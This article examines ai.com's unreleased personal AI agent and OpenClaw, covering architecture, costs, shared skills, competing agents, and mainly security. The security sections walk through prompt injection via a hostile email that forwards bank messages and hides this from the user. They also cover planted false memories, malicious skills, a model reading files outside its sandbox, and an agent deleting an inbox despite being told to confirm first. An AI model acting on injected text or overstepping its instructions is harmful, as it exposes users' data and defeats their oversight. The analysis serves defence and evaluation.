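ai.com has not published a technical description of its agent. The best guide is the documentation for OpenClaw, since Marszalek has said that ai.com uses it. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* sets out the order of events from an incoming message to a saved result.

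Take again the dentist's appointment that clashes with a meeting. Suppose it falls on a Tuesday, and the user writes from their phone to ask the agent to move it. The task might go like this:

1. The software receives the message and finds the conversation it belongs to. It handles one request at a time in each conversation, so that two tasks can't alter the same record at once.
2. It assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will receive. The prompt contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available skills, background on the user, the earlier conversation and the new request.
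3. The model produces a command to look up Tuesday in the calendar. The software runs the command and adds the result to the prompt. The dentist is at 3:00, and the meeting lasts from 2:30 to 4:00.
4. The software calls the model again with the longer prompt. The model now produces a command to list free afternoons, and the calendar returns Wednesday and Thursday.
5. On the third call, the model drafts an email asking the dentist for either day. The software can stop here and ask the user for permission to send it.
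6. The user agrees, and the software sends the email. The model writes a short message telling the user what has happened, and the software saves the conversation.
7. When the dentist replies, the software starts the loop again with the saved conversation in the prompt. The agent then changes the calendar entry.

The model itself keeps no record of step 3 when it reaches step 5, so the software has to resend the whole history with every call. This makes a long task expensive.

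Code outside the model also enforces permissions. OpenClaw lets developers add code that checks each command before it runs and blocks it if necessary. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a kit for building agents that has similar controls over tools and permissions, as well as limits on cost. ai.com called its agent "permission-based" but has not specified which actions would need approval. Marszalek told TBPN that using the agent "cannot feel like a chore", so he presumably wanted it to ask for approval sparingly.

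Agents also need to be much more reliable than chatbots, because small errors accumulate. If any mistake ruins a task, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes only about 82% of ten-step tasks. At 99.5% per step, it finishes about 95%. Real agents do better than this because they can notice some mistakes and try again, but a modest improvement in the model could still turn a frustrating prototype into a usable one. That may be what happened at ai.com when Opus 4.5 arrived.

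### OpenClaw's parts and origin

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, built the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 to help organise his digital life, according to AFP's *OpenClaw's AI agent does everything, even social media* (2026). He called it Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* recounts that Anthropic raised trademark concerns, so Steinberger renamed it Moltbot, a reference to how lobsters molt to grow. He didn't like that name and changed it to OpenClaw a few days later.

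People used it to send and summarise email, manage calendars and check in for flights by messaging it from an ordinary chat app. *Architecture Overview*, an unofficial guide, divides the program into several parts. The central one, the gateway, runs continuously in the background and connects the others. It passes messages between chat apps and the language model. Tools carry out the model's commands by opening web pages, changing files or running other programs. The program stores its memory as text files on the user's computer.

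The guide also describes a "heartbeat", which starts the agent at regular intervals even when nobody has written to it. In the dentist example, a heartbeat could prompt the agent to check for a reply. Marszalek wanted ai.com's agent to act as a "chief of staff" that gets things done without waiting for instructions, which would require something like a heartbeat.

Chat apps, language models and scheduled tasks already existed, and Steinberger combined them in a way that many people found useful. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) counted 10,000 commits, or recorded changes to the code, from 600 contributors by 15 February, less than three months after the first commit. The project also had 196,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Stars are a kind of bookmark, so they measure interest better than use.

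### The wrapper dispute

Marszalek himself called ai.com "the world's first easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw" in a post on X, which both Willison and IBTimes UK quote. He wrote that ai.com had removed the need for technical skills and strengthened the security.

Critics called ai.com a thin wrapper, a product that puts a simpler front end on someone else's software and adds little of its own. IBTimes UK asked what customers would be paying for if the underlying technology was free. It cited a review by the website AI Tool Discovery, which called ai.com an OpenClaw wrapper with managed hosting, extra security and a curated marketplace for skills. According to the review, ai.com cut setup time from several hours to about 60 seconds.

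That last figure is probably not a measurement, since it matches the 60 seconds promised in ai.com's press release.

A spokesperson answered the criticism by saying that the service combined proprietary and open-source parts. Marszalek's interview with TBPN partly supports this. He said ai.com was "adding some elements" of OpenClaw's architecture to a product it had been building for about eight months. The dates are consistent with his account. Mentat Forge's trademark application came about three weeks before the first change to OpenClaw's code, which was made on 25 November 2025, so ai.com cannot have started as a wrapper for OpenClaw.

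The agent could still have become a version of OpenClaw. Within days, Marszalek described it both as an "implementation of OpenClaw", which suggests OpenClaw with improvements, and as having "some elements" of its architecture, which could describe a mostly original product. OpenClaw became famous at about the time he decided to run the advertisement, so he may have hurriedly replaced much of his own design with it. Or he may have mentioned OpenClaw in his post because it was fashionable and made a different product easier to explain. Outsiders would need to see the code to know which.

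In its legal terms, ai.com calls its services "merely a conduit" to outside language models, in a passage disclaiming responsibility for what the models write. The phrase seems to support the critics, but it is weak evidence of how the agent was built, because a lawyer would choose it to limit liability whatever the design.

Willison thought ai.com looked like "vaporware", a product that a company announces but may never deliver, because visitors could only reserve a handle. If there was no finished product, nobody could compare it with OpenClaw to judge how much ai.com had added.

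### What hosting adds to free software

ai.com could still be useful even if it were only a wrapper around OpenClaw. Many companies make money by running free software for people who don't want to run it themselves, and OpenClaw was well suited to this in early 2026. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* warns that most people install it expecting a smarter chatbot and get a background process on their own computer. Someone has to keep that computer on, install updates, arrange access to a language model and decide which files the agent may touch.

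A hosting company supplies a machine that stays on when the user closes their laptop, and it can combine the charges for the machine and the model into one bill. It can also test skills before offering them and restore an agent from a backup when something breaks. A person who has never opened a command line might not be able to run an agent without these services.

The user gives up control in return. OpenClaw's developers advertise that a person's data stays on "your machine, not a vendor cloud", but hosting moves it to a vendor's cloud. A hosting company that holds the email and calendars of hundreds of thousands of people is also a more tempting target for attackers than any one laptop.

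People probably have less reason to pay for ai.com than they did in February, because OpenClaw has become easier to install. By November 2026, according to OpenClaw's site, a single command installed the program and everything it needed on a Mac, Windows or Linux computer. The project also had its own iPhone and Android apps and worked with 29 messaging channels. A hosting company still had something to sell, because users otherwise had to supply the computer and the model themselves.

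### OpenClaw after its creator joined OpenAI

On 15 February, a week after the Super Bowl, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation. His move could have hurt ai.com, because OpenAI would have had little reason to maintain free software for a competitor, and a project can easily decline after its founder leaves.

Neither problem seems to have occurred. The OpenClaw Foundation, an American non-profit, now employs the core developers and approves each release. It publishes the program under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it, so ai.com can still build on it without paying or asking permission. OpenAI, Amazon and the University of Michigan donate to the foundation, and the software company Red Hat became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*).

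The foundation says that its donors don't control the project and that OpenClaw is not an OpenAI product, though Steinberger's job at OpenAI still gives the company a close connection to it. If OpenAI gained too much influence, the licence would let other developers copy the existing code and continue separately.

OpenClaw's site also cites a Fast Company magazine figure of half a million systems running the program. Over the same months, ai.com released nothing, even though it had access to the code, a large marketing budget and a head start on its own design. The loss of OpenClaw is therefore not the cause of ai.com's delay.

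### Agents that teach each other

ai.com's boldest technical claim is that its agents would build the abilities they lack and share them across "millions of agents on the network". The press release called the first half of this, the building of missing abilities, the "key differentiating feature".

OpenClaw already does much of what ai.com planned. OpenClaw's *Skill format* describes a skill as a folder containing a text file of instructions and any supporting text files. The agent can write new skills for itself, and people can publish them on a free public registry, described in OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, for anyone else to install. ai.com's plan would add automatic sharing, so that nobody would have to publish or install anything.

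Suppose the dentist's booking site rejects a new appointment until the patient cancels the old one. The first agent to encounter this might try several times before working out the right order. It could then save a short skill for other agents, with the instruction to cancel first. The next agent to use the site would read the skill and book correctly on its first attempt.

The second agent's model has not changed. The agent has an extra page of instructions in its prompt, and deleting that page removes the ability. To retrain a model, a developer runs many examples through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. This takes far more computing power than adding instructions and requires access to the parameters, which the makers of many leading models keep private. A retrained model can also do better or worse on tasks that were not among the examples.

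The press release did not specify which kind of improvement ai.com meant. The company more likely meant skills, since it relied on other developers' models and mentioned skills in its legal documents.

Some evidence suggests that shared instructions would help. *Agent Skills*, a technical guide, cites a 2023 paper by Patil and colleagues on Gorilla, a language model connected to many software services. Giving the model access to the services' documentation made its requests to them more reliable, even when the services changed. A skill gives an agent similar information. But the people who build a service normally write its documentation, whereas ai.com's skills would come from agents that had just worked something out by trial and error, and some of those skills would be wrong.

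The number of skills would also be a problem. According to the same guide, an agent first loads only a list of skill names and descriptions, then opens the full instructions when a skill matches the task. If each entry takes 50 tokens (the small units of text that language models process), a list of 100 skills adds a manageable 5,000 tokens to the prompt, but a list of a million would add 50 million. ai.com would therefore need a search system to find a few relevant skills for each task, and a way to choose among the hundreds that different agents might write for the same popular website.

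ai.com would also need to check the skills. An agent that writes a bad skill for itself inconveniences one person, but automatic sharing could spread the mistake to everybody before anyone notices. A skill might also contain private details, such as the user's name and the reason for the dental appointment. ai.com promised to keep each user's data separate and to share what the agents learned from that data. It could do both if it removed the personal details first, but it has not explained how it would do that.

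ai.com could test this claim fairly easily by giving two groups of agents the same model and the same unfamiliar tasks, letting only one group use the shared skills, and comparing how many tasks each group finished. It has not published such a test.

### Why shared skills are not AGI

Even perfect sharing would not by itself produce AGI. A skill records how to do something an agent has already done. The first agent to face a new problem has to rely on its model's own ability, and a large collection of old solutions may be of little use.

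The strongest argument for Marszalek's plan is that most work isn't new. If millions of agents recorded how to do nearly every routine office task, the network might cover a large part of what people do at a desk, which is close to some definitions of AGI. But it would still depend on better models for anything its agents had never managed before.

Marszalek's own experience points the same way. By his account, months of work on the product achieved less than one new model from Anthropic.

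Developers can make a model more generally capable by retraining it, but retraining on records of rescheduled appointments would mostly produce a model that is good at rescheduling appointments. Reaching AGI this way would require practice at errands to carry over to very different kinds of work, and ai.com has given no reason to think it would.

*Agents Unleashed*, an early 2026 commentary on the excitement around OpenClaw, described agents as nowhere near AGI but potentially "immensely useful". Models have improved a great deal since then, so its assessment of agents' abilities is dated.

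### What it would cost to run

A free agent costs its provider money every month. The bill has two main parts, the virtual machine and the language model, and a simple formula combines them:

monthly cost = users × (machine hours × hourly price + tokens × price per token)

Marszalek told TBPN that about 300,000 people had signed up. The other numbers here are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. If each user had a small virtual machine that cost one cent an hour and ran all month, or 730 hours, it would cost $7.30 per user.

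Suppose also that each user gives the agent three tasks a day, or 90 a month. Each task takes eight calls to the model, and each call uses 10,000 tokens, mostly instructions and history that the software resends each time. That is 7.2 million tokens a month. At $1 per million tokens, the model costs $7.20 per user, about the same as the machine.

The total is $14.50 per user, or $4.35 million a month for all 300,000. Changing one assumption at a time gives a sense of the range:

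| Scenario | Machine, per user | Model, per user | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $7.30 | $7.20 | $4.35 million |
| Machine runs only 30 hours a month | $0.30 | $7.20 | $2.25 million |
| Agent also checks for work every half hour | $7.30 | $21.60 | $8.67 million |
| Better model at $5 per million tokens | $7.30 | $36.00 | $12.99 million |

The third scenario is the most awkward for ai.com because an agent that checks for work every half hour calls the model 1,440 times a month, twice as often as the user's tasks require. The "chief of staff" that Marszalek described would therefore spend more of its budget on these checks than on tasks, unless ai.com used a cheaper model for the checks or started the agent only when a new message arrived.

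Real costs could be well below these figures. Many people who sign up for a free service hardly use it, and model providers often give discounts for text that repeats from one call to the next. But the formula leaves out customer support, security and the engineers' salaries.

ai.com seems to have planned for the expense. Its press release offered paying subscribers "increased input tokens", which implies a limit for everyone else. A free allowance of one million tokens a month, for example, would pay for about 12 tasks of the size assumed here. That might be enough to try the agent but not to rely on it.

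Marszalek's longer-term vision, a network of a billion agents, is harder to finance. At $14.50 each, the agents would cost $14.5 billion a month, so the network would need much lower prices or very many paying customers.

A small first release would still have been affordable. Under the starting assumptions, 10,000 agents would cost $145,000 a month to run, which is little compared with the $70 million the venture's founder had paid for its web address.

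## Whether such an agent can be made safe for the public

ai.com advertised its agent as private, secure and "permission-based", but no independent technical audit of it has come to light. The evidence on whether such an agent can be safe therefore comes from OpenClaw and similar agents. OpenClaw is the closest comparison because Marszalek called ai.com an implementation of it, though ai.com may have corrected some of its faults.

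In its February press release, *ai.com Launches Autonomous AI Agents to Accelerate the Arrival of AGI*, ai.com promised each user a separate secure environment, separate encryption keys and limits on what the agent could do. Researchers have found four main problems with personal agents: prompt injection, harmful text in an agent's memory, malicious skills, and exposed passwords or access keys. ai.com's safeguards would probably help most with exposed access keys and least with prompt injection.

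### A hostile email

Prompt injection is text in a web page, message or file that an agent mistakes for instructions from its user. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an AI industry group, traces the problem to the lack of a clear boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. An ordinary email program only displays a stranger's message, but an agent puts it into the same prompt as its user's request, and the model has to work out which words to act on.

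Suppose the agent that wrote to the dentist is now waiting for an answer, and a hostile message arrives first:

1. The user asks whether the dentist has replied. The software fetches the new emails and adds them to the prompt.
2. One email comes from a stranger. It includes a passage asking AI assistants to forward the user's recent bank messages to an outside address.
3. The model mistakes the passage for a request from the user. It produces one command to find the bank messages and another to forward them.
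4. The software runs both commands, because the user has allowed the agent to read and send email.
5. The model tells the user that the dentist has offered Wednesday. That is true, but the user learns nothing about the bank messages.

Most people read only the agent's final reply, so they would miss an attack that leaves no sign there. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public contest in which attackers generally had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the reply. In one scenario, a fake marketing email had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from a summary. A ban on outgoing email would not stop that attack, because it doesn't send anything.

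Similar attacks have worked outside contests. Matvey Kukuy, the chief executive of Archestra.AI, sent an email containing a prompt injection to an inbox connected to OpenClaw and asked the agent to check the mail. The agent handed over a private key from the computer, according to *Don't get pinched*, a review of OpenClaw by the security company Kaspersky.

Criminals also use the method Kukuy demonstrated. In January an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers used an AI system to sort bug reports. By exploiting further weaknesses, the attacker got OpenClaw installed on thousands of computers without their owners' consent, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. By August criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

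### What a separate computer protects

In the dentist example, even a perfectly isolated virtual machine would not stop the agent from reading and forwarding the bank messages. The agent does this through the user's own email account, without breaking out of the machine, and the email provider accepts the commands because they come with a valid access token.

If an attacker takes over one user's agent, a well-built virtual machine keeps the attacker away from other users' files. It also protects the user's own laptop, which an agent installed there could damage. James Wilson, a technology editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that too many people were running OpenClaw on personal devices without such isolation. ai.com's design would provide it.

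Isolation can fail, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Mythos 5.1 model reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. A similar flaw could be more serious on a service with hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, because the files outside a sandbox might belong to another customer.

Separate encryption keys have a similar limit, because anyone who controls the agent can have it read the protected files. According to its international *Privacy Notice*, ai.com also shares users' inputs with outside language model providers, under those providers' own terms. A user's privacy would therefore depend partly on companies that ai.com has not named.

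Isolation also doesn't prevent accidents. In February, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. A hosted agent could have deleted the same emails, and its owner would have had no physical access to the computer running it, so ai.com would need a reliable stop button.

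### OpenClaw's record in early 2026

OpenClaw's first problem was that many owners had left their agents' passwords and access keys within reach of strangers. An agent needs one of these for each account it uses. Kaspersky reported that in late January a researcher found nearly a thousand OpenClaw installations open to the internet without any login. The program accepted connections from its own computer without a login, and a common setup mistake made outside connections appear to come from that computer.

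Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, gained access to keys, accounts and months of private chats this way. He could also send messages as the owner. In an X post quoted by Krebs on Security, he warned that an intruder could change what the owner saw, for instance by filtering out some messages.

A hosting company can prevent this more easily than thousands of hobbyists can, because it sets up every machine and can require a login on all of them. This is the best argument for ai.com's claim to have made OpenClaw safer. But one mistake in the company's standard setup could expose every customer at once.

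Kaspersky counted more than 230 malicious skills published between 27 January and 1 February on GitHub and ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. Users downloaded them thousands of times. Many posed as trading bots or financial assistants, with convincing documentation, and tricked people into installing software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. ai.com had promised an agent that could trade stocks, so its customers would probably have looked for trading skills.

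O'Reilly tested ClawHub himself and showed how easily an attacker could reach OpenClaw users through a skill published there. Nobody moderated the uploads at the time, according to Kaspersky. An audit in late January found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, eight of them critical.

These findings come from the program's first few months, so they are a poor guide to its security at the end of 2026. Some of the faults have ordinary fixes, such as requiring a login by default. OpenClaw also gained a command that checks an installation's security settings, and Kaspersky advised owners to run it regularly. But a secure default only helps people who keep it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, April 2026) cites a news report of more than 220,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. That figure may include installations that outsiders could reach but that still required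 a password.

ai.com's claim to have secured OpenClaw is plausible, but repackaging the program does not automatically make it safer. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) compared it with five related products in more than 1,200 rounds of attacks. Attacks on OpenClaw succeeded 19% of the time. One variant, MaxClaw, did slightly better at 16%, while the other four ranged from 30% to 55%. Some of the difference may come from the models behind each product.

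### Harmful text in memory

OpenClaw loads its memory files into the prompt at the start of each session, so an attacker who gets a false statement into those files can affect the agent long after the original message is gone. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes the same danger from hidden text on a web page, which an agent may store as a fact and rely on weeks later in an unrelated task.

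Wang and colleagues tested this on a working copy of OpenClaw connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and a computer's files. They ran 88 cases on each of four models and repeated the tests five times. In one case, they planted a false note that the owner routinely issued refunds. When they later asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent, which had asked for confirmation before the note was planted, refunded recent charges without asking.

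The agents carried out harmful actions in 24.6% of cases on average without any planted material. The rate rose to 74.4% with false memories, 68.3% with malicious skills, and 64.3% when the researchers altered the files that describe the owner and the agent's rules. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant, but its rate still rose from 10% to between 33% and 55%.

The researchers gave the agent its instructions through Telegram, a chat app an owner would normally use. A stranger's email might be less likely to change the agent's memory, so the study probably overstates how easily an outsider could do it. The study is better evidence of what happens once false text is in the agent's files.

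Wang and colleagues tested an obvious defence, which is to make the agent cautious about changing its memory. The share of harmful changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%, but the agents also rejected most legitimate changes. Without the defence they had accepted all legitimate changes, and with it no model accepted more than 13.2%. That is a serious drawback for ai.com, whose *User Terms and Conditions* describe an assistant that improves by learning from its user's interactions and preferences.

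A better model does not necessarily help with malicious skills either. Opus 4.6 followed harmful written instructions in a skill in only 3.3% of cases, but when the harmful part was in a program that came with the skill, the agent ran it every time, because the model generally did not inspect the code. A virtual machine would limit some of the damage, since the provider could restore deleted files from a backup, but it would not undo the theft of a password.

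### How often agents follow injected instructions

Developers have made progress against prompt injection, but how often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the agent is doing and how many tries an attacker gets.

In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and roughly 3% of the attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, which is slightly encouraging for ai.com because Marszalek credited that model with making his product work. But attackers succeeded against it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

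Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out three days before the Super Bowl. In Anthropic's own tests, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attacks succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. ai.com promises an agent that can use any application, which implies this second, riskier way of working.

Later models did much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic found that attacks on Opus 5 in a web browser succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards and never succeeded with them. One safeguard scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions before they run.

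| Test | Model and setting | Sample | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models, several kinds of task | about 272,000 attempts | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| VentureBeat, citing Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer | up to 200 attempts | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th, 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards |
| The Decoder, citing Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 in a browser | 129 scenarios | 3.7% without safeguards, 0% with them |
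| The Decoder, citing Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the tests used different attacks and counted attempts differently. The contest also favoured attackers, because they could read the agent's whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues treat the contest's rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn with the agent.

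The zero for Opus 5 is impressive, but it does not rule out successful attacks. If the true success rate were 1% and the scenarios were independent, a test of 129 scenarios would still show no successes about a quarter of the time. The result also depends on safeguards in Anthropic's own products, and a company like ai.com might have to supply its own equivalents if it built its agent on the same model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was good at resisting attacks typed directly into a chat, but more vulnerable to those that arrived through tools and outside content.

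Even a low success rate for attacks matters on a large service. If each of the 300,000 people who had reportedly signed up for ai.com received one hostile email a month, and 0.5% of those emails worked, attackers would take control of 1,500 agents every month.

A practised attacker might do better than that, because most contest attempts were failed experiments and a criminal would send only the version that worked. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. If every ai.com agent ran the same software, an attack that worked on one might work on many. But ai.com could block a known attack for all its users at once, which nobody can do for OpenClaw owners running their own copies.

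Developers can also train models on examples of attacks, but more examples are not always enough. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reported in November that training on a larger but repetitive set of them had left agents easier to hijack.

### Permission and its limits

ai.com's promise of a "permission-based" agent could address the hostile email directly. If the software had paused before step 4 and shown the user a request to forward bank messages to an unfamiliar address, most people would have refused.

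The pause has to come from code outside the model. Yue had told the model to ask for confirmation, an instruction it could fail to follow. A program that holds every outgoing email until the user presses a button does not depend on the model's judgment.

Too many approval requests would make the button useless, though. An agent that handles 90 tasks a month and asks for approval twice per task would make 180 requests, nearly all for harmless actions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through such requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. ai.com could ask only about unusual or irreversible actions, but then its software would have to recognise those actions reliably.

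Another approach is to restrict what the agent can do. Willison calls the most dangerous combination of abilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An email agent has all three. But to reschedule the dentist appointment, it could use the calendar, read only the dentist's messages, and write only to the dentist's address, so the hostile email would never enter the prompt.

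The Frontier Model Forum also describes CaMeL, a more flexible design that turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from. In the dentist example, the program might let the agent read the inbox and summarise the reply. If a stranger's email then supplied a forwarding address, fixed rules in the software could block it as untrusted, even if the model had been fooled.

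These restrictions work best when the user asks for something specific. The Decoder reported that OpenAI advises people to avoid requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Fortune (2025) quotes the company's warning that "wide latitude" gives hidden content more influence over an agent, even with safeguards. An agent that could do less would be easier to secure, but ai.com titled its home page *AI Agents That Can Do Anything You Can*.

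### The added risk of shared skills

ai.com's plan for agents to share improvements automatically would make each successful attack more valuable. Without sharing, a hostile web page that fools one agent harms one user. With sharing, it might lead that agent to write a skill containing the attacker's instructions, which the network would then pass to other agents as a useful improvement.

The attacker would need to succeed only once, which at a success rate of 0.5% would take about 200 attempts on average. Those attempts could be spread over 200 users. The same rate is therefore much less reassuring for a network without strong checks on what its agents share than for a single agent.

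A shared skill could also give away a password. An agent might write a short program to check a user's appointments and put the clinic's password directly into the code, a mistake human programmers also make. Sharing the program over the network would then expose the password.

ai.com's privacy promises do not resolve this. In its international *Privacy Notice*, the company promises not to train its internal models on users' data or their agents' output. Copying a skill to other agents involves no training, so that promise would not prevent it. The company also promises to use a customer's data "solely to provide and maintain your isolated environment". Read strictly, that seems to rule out shared skills altogether.

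A safer network would check each skill before sharing it. Software could search the skill for passwords and names, and a reviewer could run it in a sandbox with invented data to see what it tried to do. Some developers already limit outside tools to a directory of approved ones, according to the Frontier Model Forum. But if millions of agents wrote skills, people could review only a small fraction, and a language model used as an automated reviewer might be vulnerable to prompt injection.

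Digital signing would help agents detect skills altered after approval. When ai.com approved a skill, it would use a secret key to produce a signature that matches only that exact version. Each agent would check the signature before installing the skill and reject any copy that didn't match. The signature would establish who approved the skill, but a harmful skill that got past the reviewers would also have a valid signature.

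Permission limits would contain the damage from a malicious skill. A skill for booking appointments needs access only to the calendar and one website. If the software blocked access to everything else, a malicious version could tamper with the user's appointments but could not read their bank messages. ai.com has not disclosed whether it planned any of these checks.

### Critics and developers

In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, says that giving AI agents more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous. Ben Seri, a founder of Zafran Security, advised ordinary users to treat OpenClaw like a highly explosive material in a chemistry lab. Educated Guesswork (2026), a July draft on AI security policy, states that nobody knows how to secure such agents completely.

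Developers largely accept that last point and release agents anyway. OpenAI offers no guarantee against prompt injection, but expects to reduce the risk by finding attacks and responding quickly. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective attacks to social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on people. The comparison helps the developers' case, since companies employ human assistants who sometimes fall for fraud and manage the risk by limiting what each assistant can approve.

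The developers have the better argument about narrow tasks. An agent that reschedules appointments is useful without access to a bank account, and attack rates fell sharply during 2026. The critics are more persuasive about the product ai.com advertised, which would trade stocks, send messages and use any application for people with no technical knowledge. Those customers would be the least likely to notice a bad permission setting, and a mistaken trade can be impossible to reverse.

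### Security as a possible cause of the delay

Security problems could explain why ai.com did not release its agent. Most of the OpenClaw findings became public within weeks of the Super Bowl, when the company was supposed to be sending out its first agents. Marszalek also had more to lose than a hobbyist developer, because a theft through ai.com could damage Crypto.com, whose customers trust it with their money.

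But neither ai.com nor Crypto.com has given security as the reason for the delay, and some of the evidence suggests it wasn't. Researchers had already reported exposed OpenClaw servers and malicious skills when Marszalek promised a rollout within 48 hours. The company could also have released a limited agent that managed a calendar and had no access to email or money. Its terms already allowed for beta features that "may not meet the same security or compliance standards" as the rest of the service.

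## What competitors and Crypto.com released meanwhile

Other companies released limited agents during 2026 and then widened access in stages. By December, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots could do much of what ai.com had advertised in February. Crypto.com also released AI products, but not the ai.com agent.

### From office work to personal errands

In March, Anthropic added computer use to Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks. With computer use, the model receives pictures of the screen and responds with clicks and keystrokes, so it can operate programs that weren't designed for it. ai.com promised an agent that can use any application, which would require this ability. Claude Cowork works on the customer's own computer, whereas ai.com's agent would come with one.

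Marszalek had credited an Anthropic model with making his product work. If ai.com still relied on Anthropic's models in March, it was competing with its own supplier.

OpenAI followed on 9 July with ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), this agent collects information from email, calendars and workplace apps and turns it into spreadsheets, presentations or small web apps. It can spend hours on one project. In the desktop app, it can also click and type in programs on the user's computer. OpenAI made the desktop app available worldwide and on its free plan.

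ChatGPT Work can start a job on a schedule or when a new message arrives, much like the "chief of staff" that Marszalek described. But OpenAI's examples were about budgets, sales leads and marketing campaigns, so people who mainly wanted help with personal tasks, such as a dentist's appointment, were not the obvious customers.

Dots, which OpenAI released on 29 September, are closer to what ai.com promised. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to IBTimes' *OpenAI Is Entering The Agent Field With 'Dots'* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television whose price drops by $300 a few weeks after the user buys it. The Dot detects the price drop, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

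At first, a personal Dot required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). On 2 December, OpenAI added Dots to its $20 Plus plan and opened them to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) attributed the later European release to the time needed for regulatory approvals.

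Computing costs were a major reason for the price. In *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Forlini (2026) reported that an OpenAI executive had called the abilities behind Dots "compute-heavy" and said a wider release would depend on greater efficiency. OpenAI then began sending different tasks to different models. By OpenAI's own measurement, harder everyday tasks cost about one-seventh as much on its newer GPT-6.2 Sol as on GPT-6 Astra, the model Dots launched with.

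ai.com may have had the same problem with costs. But OpenAI dealt with it by releasing Dots to a small group who paid a high price, and it used their experience to improve the product before December.

The agents from OpenAI and Meta compare with ai.com's promise as follows:

| | ai.com (promised) | ChatGPT Work | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Announced 6 February, not released | 9 July | 8 September | 29 September |
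| Price | Paid tiers planned, no prices published | Part of ChatGPT plans, including the free plan on desktop | Free, with paid plans for heavier use | From $100 a month, then $20 from 2 December |
| Countries | Terms for US and international customers | Desktop app worldwide | US, then Canada, then the European Union | Selected markets, with most of Europe added on 2 December |
| What it can act on | Any application | Connected apps and websites, plus local files and programs on desktop | Websites and the accounts a user connects, such as email | Websites and more than 4,000 apps |
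| Where it runs | A separate computer for each agent | The cloud or the user's own computer | A dedicated virtual machine | A dedicated cloud computer |
| When it asks permission | "Permission-based", without details | Before important actions, with settings the user controls | Before sensitive actions, such as sending email or buying something | Depends on the user's rules; US users approve purchases |

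### Muse, the closest match

Meta released Muse on 8 September, seven months after ai.com's advertisement. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a personal agent for people with no technical experience, with its own virtual machine and browser. Muse remembers what its user has told it, continues working after they close the app and makes suggestions unprompted. ai.com had described its own agent in much the same way in its press release and in Marszalek's interview with TBPN.

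Meta explained the design in far more detail than ai.com had. If a user asks Muse to move the dentist's appointment from the earlier example, Muse can look at the calendar and draft an email, but a second agent, called the Sentinel, must approve anything that reaches the internet. Meta runs the Sentinel on the same virtual machine as Muse but keeps the two separate. Sending an email counts as a sensitive action, so the user must approve it too.

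The same arrangement gives some protection against a hostile email. If a message tricked Muse into trying to forward bank records, the Sentinel or the user could still block it, though either might let it through.

Meta also lets Muse use stored passwords without giving it access to the passwords themselves or to card details. Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that generates a single-use card number. A user can let Muse read email without letting it send any, and can review a record of what it has done and plans to do.

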